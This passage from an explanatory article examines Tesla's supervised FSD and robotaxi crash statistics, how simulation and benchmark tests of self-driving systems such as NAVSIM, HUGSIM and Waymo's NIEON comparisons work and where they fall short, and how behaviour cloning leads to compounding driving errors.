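Tesla rightly considers the comparison with its own manually driven cars more valid. In the European dashboard's data, manually driven Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, had one major collision per two million miles. Even without FSD, they went three times as far between major collisions as the average American vehicle in Tesla's figures. Much of the eightfold difference therefore reflects the cars, their owners, the roads they use and the mismatch between tows and airbag deployments.

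### The European dashboard

Tesla wanted European regulators to exempt FSD from rules written for simpler driver assistance. Such an exemption requires evidence of equivalent safety, but the dashboard's collision data come from North America. The data cover January to October 2025 and include only FSD cars with Hardware 4, Tesla's newer computer. Tesla says it spent several months auditing the data with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority.

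The table compares major collisions with FSD and in manually driven Teslas with active safety features.

| Type of road | FSD collisions | FSD miles | FSD rate per million miles | Manual rate per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 142 | 1,206 million | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% | 34–54% |
| Arterial (main through road) | 29 | 201 million | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% | 55–78% |
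| Urban collector (busier local road) | 162 | 423 million | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% | 41–57% |
| Local access (residential or service road) | 49 | 82 million | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% | 21–55% |

Minor collisions were 48% to 59% less frequent with FSD. Chance can't explain differences this large.

Separating the road types matters because 63% of FSD miles were on highways, compared with 46% of manual miles. If the table combined all roads, FSD would appear to have 61% fewer major collisions, but the reduction would be 49% if manual drivers had covered the same mix of roads.

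The 2024 data on the same page are less favourable to FSD. On local access roads, FSD had 1.04 major collisions per million miles and manual driving had 1.02. On urban collectors, FSD's rate was only 13% lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Almost all of FSD's measured advantage on these streets appeared within a year. Better software is a plausible reason, because Tesla released a major new version at the end of 2024. But FSD mileage also grew about 4.5 times, so the mix of drivers and places may have changed too.

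The dashboard's European figures are weaker evidence. Tesla's engineering cars covered 793,000 miles in eight countries without a collision that the company attributes to FSD. At the North American rates for manually driven Teslas with active safety features, ordinary drivers would have about a 20% chance of covering that distance without a major or minor collision. Tesla also used trained drivers, and its claim leaves out collisions it attributes to other causes.

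Tesla also ran more than 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six European cities. Each test was an encounter with a road feature such as a crossing or traffic light. Tesla reports a pass rate above 99% and no safety-critical events. These tests show that FSD can handle many ordinary situations on European roads, but not how often it would crash there. European customers are now producing a larger record. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026) reports that FSD was available in nine EU countries by October and that users there had driven more than 160 million km with it.

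### What the supervisor contributes

All the customer data come from FSD used with a person ready to correct it. If the software made a mistake that would cause a major collision every 20,000 miles, and drivers caught 99.5% of those mistakes, the software and driver together would have one major collision every four million miles, half the rate of the manually driven Teslas on the dashboard. Without a supervisor, the same software would have major collisions 200 times as often.

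Tesla accepts part of this argument. It attributes the low collision rates to the whole system, including driver monitoring and the driver's ability to take over, and says it is wrong to judge the software's manoeuvres alone. That is reasonable for a product that requires supervision, but it means the figures can't show whether a Tesla is safe with nobody at the wheel.

FSD could make driving more dangerous if the people supervising it stopped paying attention. As some evidence against this, Tesla reports that on North American highways, its cabin monitoring detected 67% fewer signs of fatigue per mile with FSD than in manual driving. But a camera's estimate of drowsiness doesn't show how quickly a driver would notice that the car was about to make a mistake.

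### When drivers choose to use FSD

Drivers decide when to turn FSD on, and they may avoid it when driving is difficult. This selection bias could make FSD look safer than it is. Suppose that manual driving on a type of city street causes 0.4 major collisions per million miles in easy conditions and 2.0 in hard ones, such as heavy rain or a confusing junction. If a quarter of manual miles are hard, the overall manual rate is 0.8. If only 5% of FSD miles are hard, the FSD rate is 0.48, even if FSD drives exactly as well as people do in the same conditions. FSD would then seem to reduce collisions by 40%, which is the reduction Tesla reports on local access roads.

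Separating collisions by road type removes only some of this bias. Tesla says its fleet comparisons don't control for traffic density, weather, time of day, or how often drivers face difficult situations such as unprotected turns and roadworks. It describes the results as associations, not as estimates of FSD's causal effect.

The bias could also make FSD look less safe than it is. If tired drivers turn it on to get home, FSD would be used on some of the riskiest trips. The cars also differ. Tesla limits the FSD group to cars with Hardware 4 but sets no such limit on the manual group, so FSD's collisions come from newer cars, which may have better brakes and sensors and more careful owners.

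A fairer test would compare driving on the same streets, in the same weather and at the same hour. Randomly making FSD unavailable on some trips would be better still, because drivers' choices could not then make conditions differ between the two groups. Without such evidence, we can say only that people supervising FSD probably have fewer severe collisions than they would driving without it, and that the true reduction could be much smaller than 40% to 69%.

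### Federal reports on supervised driving

Tesla also files federal reports on crashes involving its supervised systems, FSD and the simpler Autopilot. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) counts nearly 4,000 of these reports, about 85% of the industry's total. Tesla has withheld the crash narrative in 99.9% of its reports, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. Outsiders therefore can't tell what FSD did before most of these crashes.

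*Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla had a record 236 such crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal. Hardware 4 cars drove about 235 million miles a month with FSD in the third quarter of 2025, and subscriptions grew by 67% over the following year. If mileage grew equally fast, these cars drove roughly 390 million miles with FSD in July 2026. At RAND's rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, average American driving would cause about four deaths over that distance. Autopilot and older cars added more miles, so the July figure doesn't show that supervised Teslas are deadlier than average. It also doesn't show that they are safer than comparable new cars, which have fewer deaths per mile than the average vehicle.

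*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a financial newsletter, argues that FSD is getting worse. It counts 950 crashes under supervised FSD in which an airbag opened from January to September 2026, up from about 350 a year earlier. It also notes that city driving rose from 36% to 42% of FSD miles. If FSD's rate of major collisions on each type of road stayed at the dashboard's 2025 level, that shift would still raise the overall rate by about 7%. Whether FSD has become more dangerous depends mainly on how much its mileage grew, which the crash reports don't record.

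### Rebuilding the robotaxi record

Tesla's robotaxis began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with a human safety monitor in the front seat. In January 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that Tesla had begun offering rides without monitors in a few cars. By July, driverless rides were available in six metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida, according to *Tesla Robotaxi passes 2.4 million paid miles* (Juurikas, 2026).

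The table combines crash counts from federal reports with mileage from Tesla's announcements. The split at the end of July is an estimate based on the 380,000 driverless miles Tesla announced that month and the one million it announced in early September.

| Robotaxi driving | Reported crashes | Miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors, June 2025 to mid-January 2026 | 14 | About 800,000 | 57,000 |
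| Driverless, to July 2026 | 9 | About 450,000 | 50,000 |
| Driverless, August and September 2026 | 15 | About 1.55 million | 103,000 |
| All driverless, to September 2026 | 24 | About 2 million | 83,000 |

The driverless crash counts come from Motorhead. The total distance, nearly 3.2 million km, comes from Tesla's third-quarter results, as reported by 苏. Motorhead stresses that driverless crashes rose from three in July to nine in August. But mileage rose faster, so the crash rate fell by about half. With so few crashes, the fall could be due to chance.

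Motorhead counts another 19 crashes in cars with monitors. Their rate is harder to calculate because Tesla's paid mileage covers all its markets, including the San Francisco Bay Area, where an employee is in every car, according to Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles. All 14 crashes by mid-January happened in Austin, so if the 800,000 paid miles include Bay Area rides, as seems likely, the Austin cars crashed more often than once per 57,000 miles. Longport reports that Tesla had driven only 250,000 miles in Austin without anyone in the driver's seat by its October 2025 results call. But the paid mileage leaves out trips without a customer, which would make the crash rate look too high.

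Other counts broadly agree with Motorhead's. Torque News examined Tesla's first 18 robotaxi reports and found two with injuries, one of which required hospital treatment. Motorhead also found two injury crashes among its 19 crashes with monitors. The main doubt is whether Motorhead counted supervised Cybercabs as driverless. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, describes eight crashes, four of which involved test cars with a human supervisor. If Motorhead mistakenly included all four, the corrected driverless total would be 20.

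### Crashes under remote control

A remote worker was driving the car in five of Tesla's robotaxi crashes, three of them after driverless rides began. Motorhead found that in four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't proceed before the remote worker took control. Tesla still marked the automation as engaged in all five reports, and in two it mentioned the remote worker only in the narrative.

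One crash happened on a dead-end street in Houston. A Model Y stopped and requested help, and a remote worker then drove it onto a grassy slope and into a tree stump at 2 mph, according to ArenaEV. In July, Walford (2026) described the federal report on the crash in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*. That same month, Elluswamy told investors that any reports involved others hitting stationary Teslas, according to Smart Cities Dive. The Houston crash was minor, but it doesn't fit that description, because the Tesla was moving and hit the stump.

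These crashes belong in the driverless record, as does any harm from remote staff. Without the three since January, the total would fall from 24 to 21. Companies don't file crash reports for remote takeovers that go well, so Loynds's observation that every takeover in the reports ended in a collision is true by definition. Motorhead found no crashes under remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox.

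### Did the robotaxis crash nine times as often as people?

In February 2026, *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) cited Electrek's estimate that Tesla's robotaxis crashed once every 57,000 miles. *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) compared this with two figures for human drivers. Tesla's own figure is one minor collision per 229,000 miles, which means the robotaxis crashed four times as often as people. The other figure, based on federal data, is one crash per 500,000 miles, which means they crashed eight times as often, or almost nine without rounding.

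Neither comparison counts the same kind of crash on both sides. In two of the robotaxi crashes, the car reversed into something at 1 or 2 mph. Such an impact can't change a car's speed by the 5 mph that Tesla requires to count a minor collision, and few people would report it to the police. Other crashes were more serious. One robotaxi hit a fixed object at 17 mph while driving straight ahead, and Tesla later amended its report of a July 2025 crash to say that someone had been taken to hospital.

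The 500,000-mile figure is also based on crashes rather than crashed vehicles. Americans have about 3.3 police-reported crashed vehicles per million miles, or about one every 300,000 miles. Correcting this alone reduces the ratio from almost nine to about five.

IIHS judged that 22% of the automated-vehicle crashes it studied were reportable. If the same share applied to Tesla, a human driver would have reported about three of the 14 crashes, or one per 260,000 miles. That is close to the human figure of one per 300,000 miles.

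But the 95% interval for three crashes is 0.6 to 8.8, or from one per 1.3 million miles to one per 91,000. Tesla's rate could have been anywhere from a quarter of the national human rate to more than three times it. The 22% share is also uncertain because it comes mostly from Waymo and Cruise crashes before NHTSA relaxed its reporting rules in June 2025. Tesla's robotaxi service began just afterward, so a larger share of its reported crashes may be serious enough for a police report.

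The claim that the robotaxis crashed up to nine times as often as people is therefore unsupported, but the correction doesn't show that they were safe. A monitor was in the car during all 14 crashes and may have prevented others.

### How the driverless cars compare

If the same 22% applies, people would have reported about five of the 24 driverless crashes, or 2.5 per million miles. The interval runs from 0.8 to 5.8, so the rate could be well below or well above the national human rate of 3.3.

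Comparing Tesla with Waymo avoids the problem of unreported human crashes. Tesla's 24 crashes work out to 12 per million miles, with an interval of about 8 to 18. Waymo had 6.0 contacts of any severity per million miles in California from July to September. Tesla's cars probably have more minor crashes per mile than Waymo's, but the comparison is rough because the fleets drive in different cities and Tesla's service is newer.

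The injury data are more encouraging for Tesla. Motorhead mentions one driverless crash that led to hospital treatment, and the reports may contain a second. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a car that drove over a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph. A passenger later said they had sought medical care. Loynds describes a separate Cybercab crash in Austin at 5 mph that caused a minor injury and involved a hospital.

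At Waymo's benchmark for Austin, human drivers would average about 6.4 injury crashes over two million miles and would have two or fewer only 5% of the time. At the lower national rate for surface streets, they would average about 3.5 and would have two or fewer 32% of the time. Tesla's driverless cars may therefore injure fewer people than human drivers do, but the result depends on the benchmark. The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* reports that Tesla often limited its service to outlying areas, where traffic may be lighter than in the places the Austin benchmark covers.

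In October 2026 NHTSA also began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three videos as evidence but no crashes. The agency has not yet decided whether to open a full investigation.

Tesla's record may soon be long enough for a better comparison. On 2 December it announced a total of ten million miles. At the national rate, human drivers would have about 33 vehicles in police-reported crashes over that distance. If Tesla's miles were all driverless, they would be enough to detect a difference of roughly a third, provided that its crash reports are detailed enough to identify the crashes that people would have reported to the police.

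## What can simulation and benchmark tests show before deployment?

Developers can collect crash statistics only after a fleet has driven many miles among people it could hurt. Before that, they have to rely on tests that replay or simulate traffic. These tests can expose dangerous faults and show which of two designs handles the same situations better, but they are much worse at predicting how often a car will crash on public roads.

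### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares a driving system's plan with a recording of what a human driver did, without using the plan to move the car.

A test that measures only how far a planned path is from a recording of a human driver can give a much better score to a plan that crashes than to one that doesn't. Suppose the recorded driver moved up to 80 cm to the left to pass a badly parked car. One system plans to drive straight on at the same speed and hits the parked car. Measured every half-second for four seconds, its path is 10, 30, 60, 80, 60, 30, 10 and 0 cm from the recording, an average of 35 cm. A second system follows the driver's path around the car but goes 1 metre per second slower. It hits nothing, but it falls further behind the recording each second, so its average error is 2.25 metres.

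In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car according to the system's plan, then shows the system the scene from the car's new position. This test would register the collision with the parked car. It would also show whether a system that has drifted towards the kerb can recover, which an open-loop test can't show because it puts the car back on the human's path before each new plan.

### Good scores without cameras

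For several years, researchers compared driving systems mainly on open-loop tests with nuScenes, a set of 1,000 short recordings, mostly from Boston and Singapore. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested a model whose only inputs were the car's recent positions, speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. It used no camera or lidar data.

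The blind model's average error over the next three seconds was 0.29 metres, against 0.37 for the best camera-based system in the comparison. The command contained some information about the correct path, because it was based on where the human driver went next, but without it the error was still only 0.35 metres. The blind model had a slightly higher collision rate, 0.19% compared with 0.14%, but that is a difference of only two or three of the 4,819 test samples.

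Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that one reason is that 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead, where continuing at the same speed is usually right. When they blanked out all of one leading system's camera images, its plans hardly got worse. Their own blind model had a lower distance error than a leading camera-based system, but its plans crossed the edge of the road in 2.9% of cases, nearly twice as often.

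*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) argues that open-loop testing is fast and useful, and that its problems come from the choice of scenes and measures. That is a fair defence of open-loop tests as a development tool, but even with better scenes, they can't show what happens after the car leaves the recorded path.

### nuPlan, NAVSIM and HUGSIM

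Three newer benchmarks address different parts of the problem.

| Benchmark | What the system receives | What happens after it plans | Other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, closed-loop | Positions of nearby objects and a map | The car moves and the system plans again, usually for 15 seconds | Follow the recording or simple rules |
| NAVSIM | Real camera and lidar recordings | The car follows its first plan for four seconds | Follow the recording |
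| HUGSIM | Realistic images generated from recordings | The car moves and the system plans again along a route | Follow simple rules or drive aggressively |

Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, built nuPlan from 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. They left out driving in heavy rain and darkness because their labelling software worked less well in those conditions. In the usual closed-loop tests, nuPlan gives the system the location of everything around the car, so a good score does not show that the car would detect a pedestrian.

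The behaviour of the simulated traffic also affects the score. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, reports scores for replaying human drivers' recorded paths in nuPlan. On one common set of scenarios, the replay scored 93.5 out of 100 when the other vehicles also followed the recording, but 80.3 when they followed simple rules. The replayed path was identical in both tests, so it could not adjust when the other vehicles departed from the recording.

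Such rules are common in driving simulators, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026). They can also favour one kind of driving software over another. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the rule-based vehicles with ones that had learned from real traffic, planners built from hand-written rules lost their advantage.

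### What a human score of 94.8 means

NAVSIM uses real sensor recordings, so it tests perception as well as planning. But the system plans only once per scene and nobody reacts to it, which is why *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes the original version as an open-loop test with simulation-based measures. *NAVSIM* (2024) gives each four-second plan a PDM score, named after the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner:

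PDM score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car hits a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object such as a barrier, and 1 otherwise.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road and 1 if it doesn't.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered, as a share of what the rule-based planner estimates the car could safely cover.
- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the car ever gets too close to a collision, assuming that it keeps its speed and direction, and 1 otherwise.
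- C (comfort) measures whether acceleration and braking are smooth.

The plan that hit the parked car would score zero because a parked car counts as a vehicle. The slower plan would lose points only for making less progress. Blind systems also score poorly. One that receives only its own motion and a navigation command scores 65.6, while the camera-based systems in the same comparison score more than 83.

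The recorded human drivers average 94.8. They score 100% for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe time to collision, 99.9% for comfort, and 87.5% for progress. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying the formula to averages, since it works scene by scene. Here the calculation is valid because both multipliers equal 1 in every human scene:

(5 × 0.875 + 5 × 1 + 2 × 0.999) / 12 = 0.948

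The human drivers therefore lost nearly all of the missing 5.2 points for driving less far than a planner that knew the exact position of everything around it. Their record is also clean partly because the researchers removed every scene in which the human scored below 80, in part to exclude labelling errors. Before that, the human average was 91.

A system can beat the human score of 94.8 while driving more dangerously than the recorded people. Suppose it hits another road user in one scene out of 100, and in the rest it scores 95% on progress and perfectly on everything else. Its overall score would be 96.9. Colliding in 1% of four-second scenes would be disastrous on the road, even allowing for NAVSIM's selection of difficult scenes. The camera-only system in *DriveZero* scored 95.3, above the human score, but that result alone does not show that it drives more safely than people.

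### Longer tests and harder traffic

In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues added a second stage to NAVSIM, using images generated from positions up to two metres to either side of the human's path and at various distances along it. The system must plan again from these positions, and those closest to where its first plan ended count most. This tests whether the system can recover from a mistake, without the need for a full simulation. The revised score also ignores a violation if the human driver committed the same one in that scene. That avoids penalising a car for crossing the centre line to pass an obstruction, but it could excuse a system for repeating a human's bad driving.

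HUGSIM tests the whole loop. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *HUGSIM*, turned recorded streets into three-dimensional scenes that a computer can draw from new viewpoints, and added vehicles that deliberately drive at the tested car. At each moment the score is:

NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 7

HUGSIM averages these values and multiplies the result by the share of the route the car completed. Without that last step, a car could score well by standing still (*MORE*, 2026).

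Scores on HUGSIM are much lower. *Latent-WAM++* (2026) reports 30.1 out of 100 across 436 scenarios, with 47% of the route completed on average, and the system that beat the human score on NAVSIM gets 46.6. These results show that a high score on four-second plans does not guarantee competent driving over a whole route. They are not estimates of how often the cars would fail on real streets, because neither system had trained on HUGSIM and some of its traffic is unusually hostile.

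In two comparisons, systems that scored well on the short tests also tended to score well on the longer ones. Cao and colleagues compared 83 planners and found that their two-stage score explained about 80% of the variation in nuPlan's closed-loop scores, against 70% for a single stage. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared NAVSIM with Bench2Drive, another closed-loop simulator. The two ranked eight systems similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Distance from a human recording had no reliable relationship with closed-loop results.

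But NAVSIM's collision measure alone had a correlation of only 0.45, partly because nearly all the systems scored above 98% on it. The system with the best collision score came third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive, which penalises slow driving. Both studies compare one simulation with another, so neither shows that a higher score means fewer crashes on public roads.

### Replaying fatal crashes

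Waymo has tested its software in simulations of 72 fatal crashes that happened in and around Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), Scanlon and colleagues reconstructed the crashes and replaced one of the vehicles in each with a simulated Waymo.

In 52 simulations, the Waymo replaced the vehicle that had started the conflict, for example by running a red light, and it avoided every crash. In the other 39, it had to respond to someone else's mistake. It avoided 32 of those crashes and made four less severe. In the remaining three, another vehicle hit it from behind and the outcome did not change.

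The 52 perfect results are weaker evidence of skill than the 39 responses, because a car that obeys traffic lights and speed limits removes the cause of many fatal crashes before any emergency begins. The software also received simulated sensor data, which may be cleaner than data from a real car's sensors. Tests based on human crashes also can't show new kinds of crash that only an automated car would cause.

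A later Waymo study compared the software with NIEON, the model of an unimpaired driver who is already watching the danger. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) reports that in fatal crashes started by someone else, NIEON prevented 84% of the risk of serious injury and Waymo's software prevented 93%. Less than half as much risk remained with the software as with NIEON.

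### Collision-avoidance tests

Waymo also uses NIEON to decide whether new software is ready. Kusano and colleagues describe a library of emergencies that other road users start, such as a driver running a red light or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. Waymo draws these from crash records, videos of near-crashes, its own test drives and engineers' knowledge of the service area. Staff act out many of them on a closed track and record the sensor data. Waymo feeds this data to each new version of the software in simulation. It uses generated sensor data for encounters too dangerous to stage.

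To pass, the software must do at least as well as NIEON in each group of related scenarios, across all vehicle conflicts combined, and across all pedestrian and cyclist conflicts combined, so that good results with cars can't hide bad results with cyclists. Waymo compares the number of collisions and the number likely to cause serious injury. The threshold for the second count is a 5% predicted chance of serious injury in a collision between vehicles, 10% for most pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and 1.5% for child pedestrians.

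NIEON is a demanding benchmark in one respect, because the simulation tries braking, swerving left and swerving right and uses the best result, while a real driver has to choose one. But Waymo sets the model's reaction time, and a slower NIEON would be easier to beat. Waymo says it uses a faster reaction time for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles.

Before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo compared the streets there with those in its existing suburban area around Chandler. Crowds of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as common in San Francisco, so engineers added scenes in which one person breaks away from a group. The engineers checked the simulator by repeating about 70 scenarios on a track with dummies. The simulator had to predict at least as many collisions as happened on the track.

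The tests do not cover a third vehicle hitting the Waymo after it brakes or swerves. This omission is significant because rear-end collisions account for nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes.

### Sampling rare dangers more often

Passing these tests does not establish a crash rate, because Waymo does not weight the scenarios by how often they occur. Simulating ordinary traffic would avoid that problem, but most of the miles would be uneventful. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* mentions tens of billions of simulated miles, but that total means little unless we know how many dangerous situations it included.

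A method called importance sampling makes dangerous events more frequent in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Each crash gets a weight:

weight = probability of the event on real roads / probability of the event in the test

Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens in one of every 10,000 encounters with another car, and the tested system crashes in 1% of those cut-ins. Its true crash rate is one per million encounters. If the simulator makes half of all encounters dangerous cut-ins, 10,000 encounters will include 5,000 cut-ins and about 50 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. The weighted total is 0.01 crashes in 10,000 encounters, or one per million, which is the true rate. Without the method, it would take 50 million encounters to see 50 crashes.

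Real traffic is harder to treat this way, because a dangerous situation can develop through many small actions by several vehicles. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng and colleagues trained simulated vehicles to choose when to make a dangerous move. They removed uneventful moments from the training data so that the vehicles learned from critical ones. They then tested a real automated car on closed tracks while feeding it simulated traffic, and estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary driving.

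The correction is accurate only if the real-world probabilities used in it are accurate. If dangerous cut-ins are twice as common as the researchers assume, the estimated rate of crashes from them will be half the true rate. Weighting also can't correct for a danger that the simulator never produces, such as a flooded road.

### Near misses and hard braking

Studying near misses is another way to learn from fewer miles, because they happen more often than crashes. One common measure is time to collision, the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 10 metres behind another and gaining on it at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds.

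The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which filmed American drivers for about a year, recorded 69 crashes, 761 near-crashes and 8,295 lesser incidents. *Near Crashes as Crash Surrogate for Naturalistic Driving Studies* (Guo et al., 2010) found that crashes and near-crashes tended to rise together, although relying on near-crashes understated how much some factors increased crash risk. Most of the crashes were minor, so the link between near-crashes and injuries is much less certain than the link to crashes in general.

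The link between near misses and injuries is even less certain for automated cars, which may not have the same ratio of one to the other as human drivers do. Hard braking is especially ambiguous because it can prevent an injury when a child is in the road but may cause one when the car is reacting to a shadow. Counts of hard braking are therefore more useful for finding events to investigate than for measuring safety.

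Waymo also simulates what would have happened if its test drivers had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) lists the collisions this method predicted alongside the real ones. The method provides evidence that would otherwise be lost when a cautious test driver takes over, but its results depend on how the simulated people behave. For example, a predicted collision becomes a near miss if the simulated cyclist brakes in time.

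### The safety case

No single test can justify putting a car on the road without a driver. That is why Waymo relies on a safety case, which breaks one large claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. A simplified version for a new city might look like this:

| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The car drives lawfully and does not start conflicts | Test drives and simulations of ordinary trips |
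| It responds well when others make mistakes | Collision-avoidance tests against NIEON |
| It stops safely if a sensor or computer fails | Deliberate failures on a test track |
| The tests resemble the city's streets | Comparison of traffic, road layouts and weather |
| The company will notice and fix new problems | Monitoring, crash reports and a procedure for withdrawing cars |

The argument has to cover why the evidence is sufficient and what would make the claim false. Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, a safety standard that lists topics a safety case should include but does not set a maximum crash rate. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes tests of normal driving, emergencies and system failures, which correspond to the first three claims in the table.

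Outsiders can examine Waymo's published methods, but Waymo has not published its full safety case. So they can't tell whether its engineers failed to test the school-bus situations that later led to a recall, or tested them and wrongly concluded that the car was ready.

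## How does a car learn to drive by copying people, and how does that fail?

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to train a car on recordings of human driving. A model learns to predict what the human driver did next from what the car observed at that moment. It can become very good at this and still drive badly, because once the model is driving, its own actions determine what the car encounters next, rather than the human's actions as in the recordings.

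### Data, loss and output

The training data consist of pairs. Each pair has a state s, which is what the car observed (camera images, for example, or the positions of nearby road users), and an action a, which is what the driver did. At ten pairs a second, an hour of driving yields 36,000 of them. The model is usually a neural network, and its parameters θ are the adjustable numbers that determine which action it produces in each state. Engineers call this mapping from states to actions a policy, written π. Training adjusts θ to make the average error over all N pairs as small as possible:

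L(θ) = (1/N) × Σ ℓ(π_θ(s_i), a_i)

The loss function ℓ measures how far the predicted action is from the driver's. According to Rahmani and colleagues, developers typically use squared error when the action is a number, such as a steering angle, and cross-entropy when the model chooses from a fixed list of actions. Cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the driver's actual choice. It is 0.11 if that probability was 90% and 2.3 if it was 10%.

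The choice of loss matters when drivers disagree. Suppose an obstacle blocks the lane, and half the recorded drivers steer two metres to the left of it and half two metres to the right. A model that outputs a single position has an average squared error of 8 if it picks either side but only 4 if it aims straight at the obstacle, so training with squared error favours driving into it. A model trained with cross-entropy can learn to give each side a 50% probability and straight ahead almost none, and the car can then commit to one side.

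Early systems output only a steering command. Newer ones usually output a planned path, a list of positions for the next few seconds.

### From ALVINN to end-to-end models

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) described a three-layer network that received images from a camera and a laser range finder and output a direction of travel. It steered a test vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University, although it had learned from simulated road images, not from a person. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) reported that the network could learn in under five minutes by watching a human driver. It drove at up to 20 mph.

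Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) returned to the idea at the chipmaker NVIDIA in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, when far more data and computing power were available. They collected about 72 hours of driving data and trained a network to steer from one front camera. They kept only footage in which the driver stayed in lane, and increased the share of curves so that the network would not be biased towards going straight. The network output 1/r, where r is the turning radius, because r becomes infinite on a straight road.

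On a typical drive in New Jersey, NVIDIA's system steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads. If each takeover lasted six seconds, as the team assumed in its simulations, a person had to take over about once every five minutes.

That network could follow a lane, but nothing in its input indicated whether to turn left or right at a junction. Later systems added navigation commands as an input, and some combined cameras with lidar. For today's end-to-end systems, developers train one model to turn sensor input into a planned path, often with intermediate tasks such as tracking vehicles and mapping lanes. They can train it in several ways, but Rahmani and colleagues note that copying human drivers is still common.

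### How small errors compound

Bojarski and colleagues warned that a network trained only on the human driver's data would slowly drift off the road. This happens through compounding error, in which one mistake makes the next more likely. If the network steers a little too far right and the car ends up 30 cm off-centre, the recordings contain few examples of how to correct it, because attentive drivers seldom let this happen. The network's next prediction is therefore less reliable, and the car may drift to 60 cm, where examples are rarer still.

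To see how fast the damage can grow, divide a drive into T steps. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses wrongly at a given step while the human is still driving, and count each bad step as a cost of 1. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the car somewhere so unfamiliar that every later step goes wrong too. A first mistake at step t then costs T − t + 1 steps. Adding up the possibilities gives an average cost of at most:

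ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1)/2

This grows with the square of the drive's length. The cost can be higher if ε is only an average and most mistakes come early, but it can't exceed εT². *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives this bound for cloning, citing earlier work by Ross and Bagnell, and points to problems in which the cost does grow this fast.

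The extra cost grows only in proportion to T if the policy makes few mistakes in the states it reaches by itself and those mistakes are recoverable. Let ε now be the error rate in those states, and let u be the most that one mistake can add to the cost of the rest of the drive if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most uεT.

The table assumes ten decisions a second and one mistake in every 10,000 decisions. For the corrected policy, it also assumes that recovering from a mistake takes two seconds, so u is 20.

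| Bad steps | One-minute drive (T = 600) | Ten-minute drive (T = 6,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, upper limit (εT²) | 36 | 3,600 |
| Cloning, if every step after the first mistake is bad | 18 | 1,490 |
| Corrected policy, upper limit (uεT) | 1.2 | 12 |

When the drive becomes ten times as long, the limit for cloning rises a hundredfold and the limit for the corrected policy rises tenfold. Both limits describe worst cases. On a real road, a car 5 cm off-centre still has a clear view of its lane and will usually recover. The two values of ε also measure different things, and an error rate of one in 10,000 is harder to achieve in the states a policy reaches through its own mistakes than in the states a careful driver visits.

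### Teaching the car to recover

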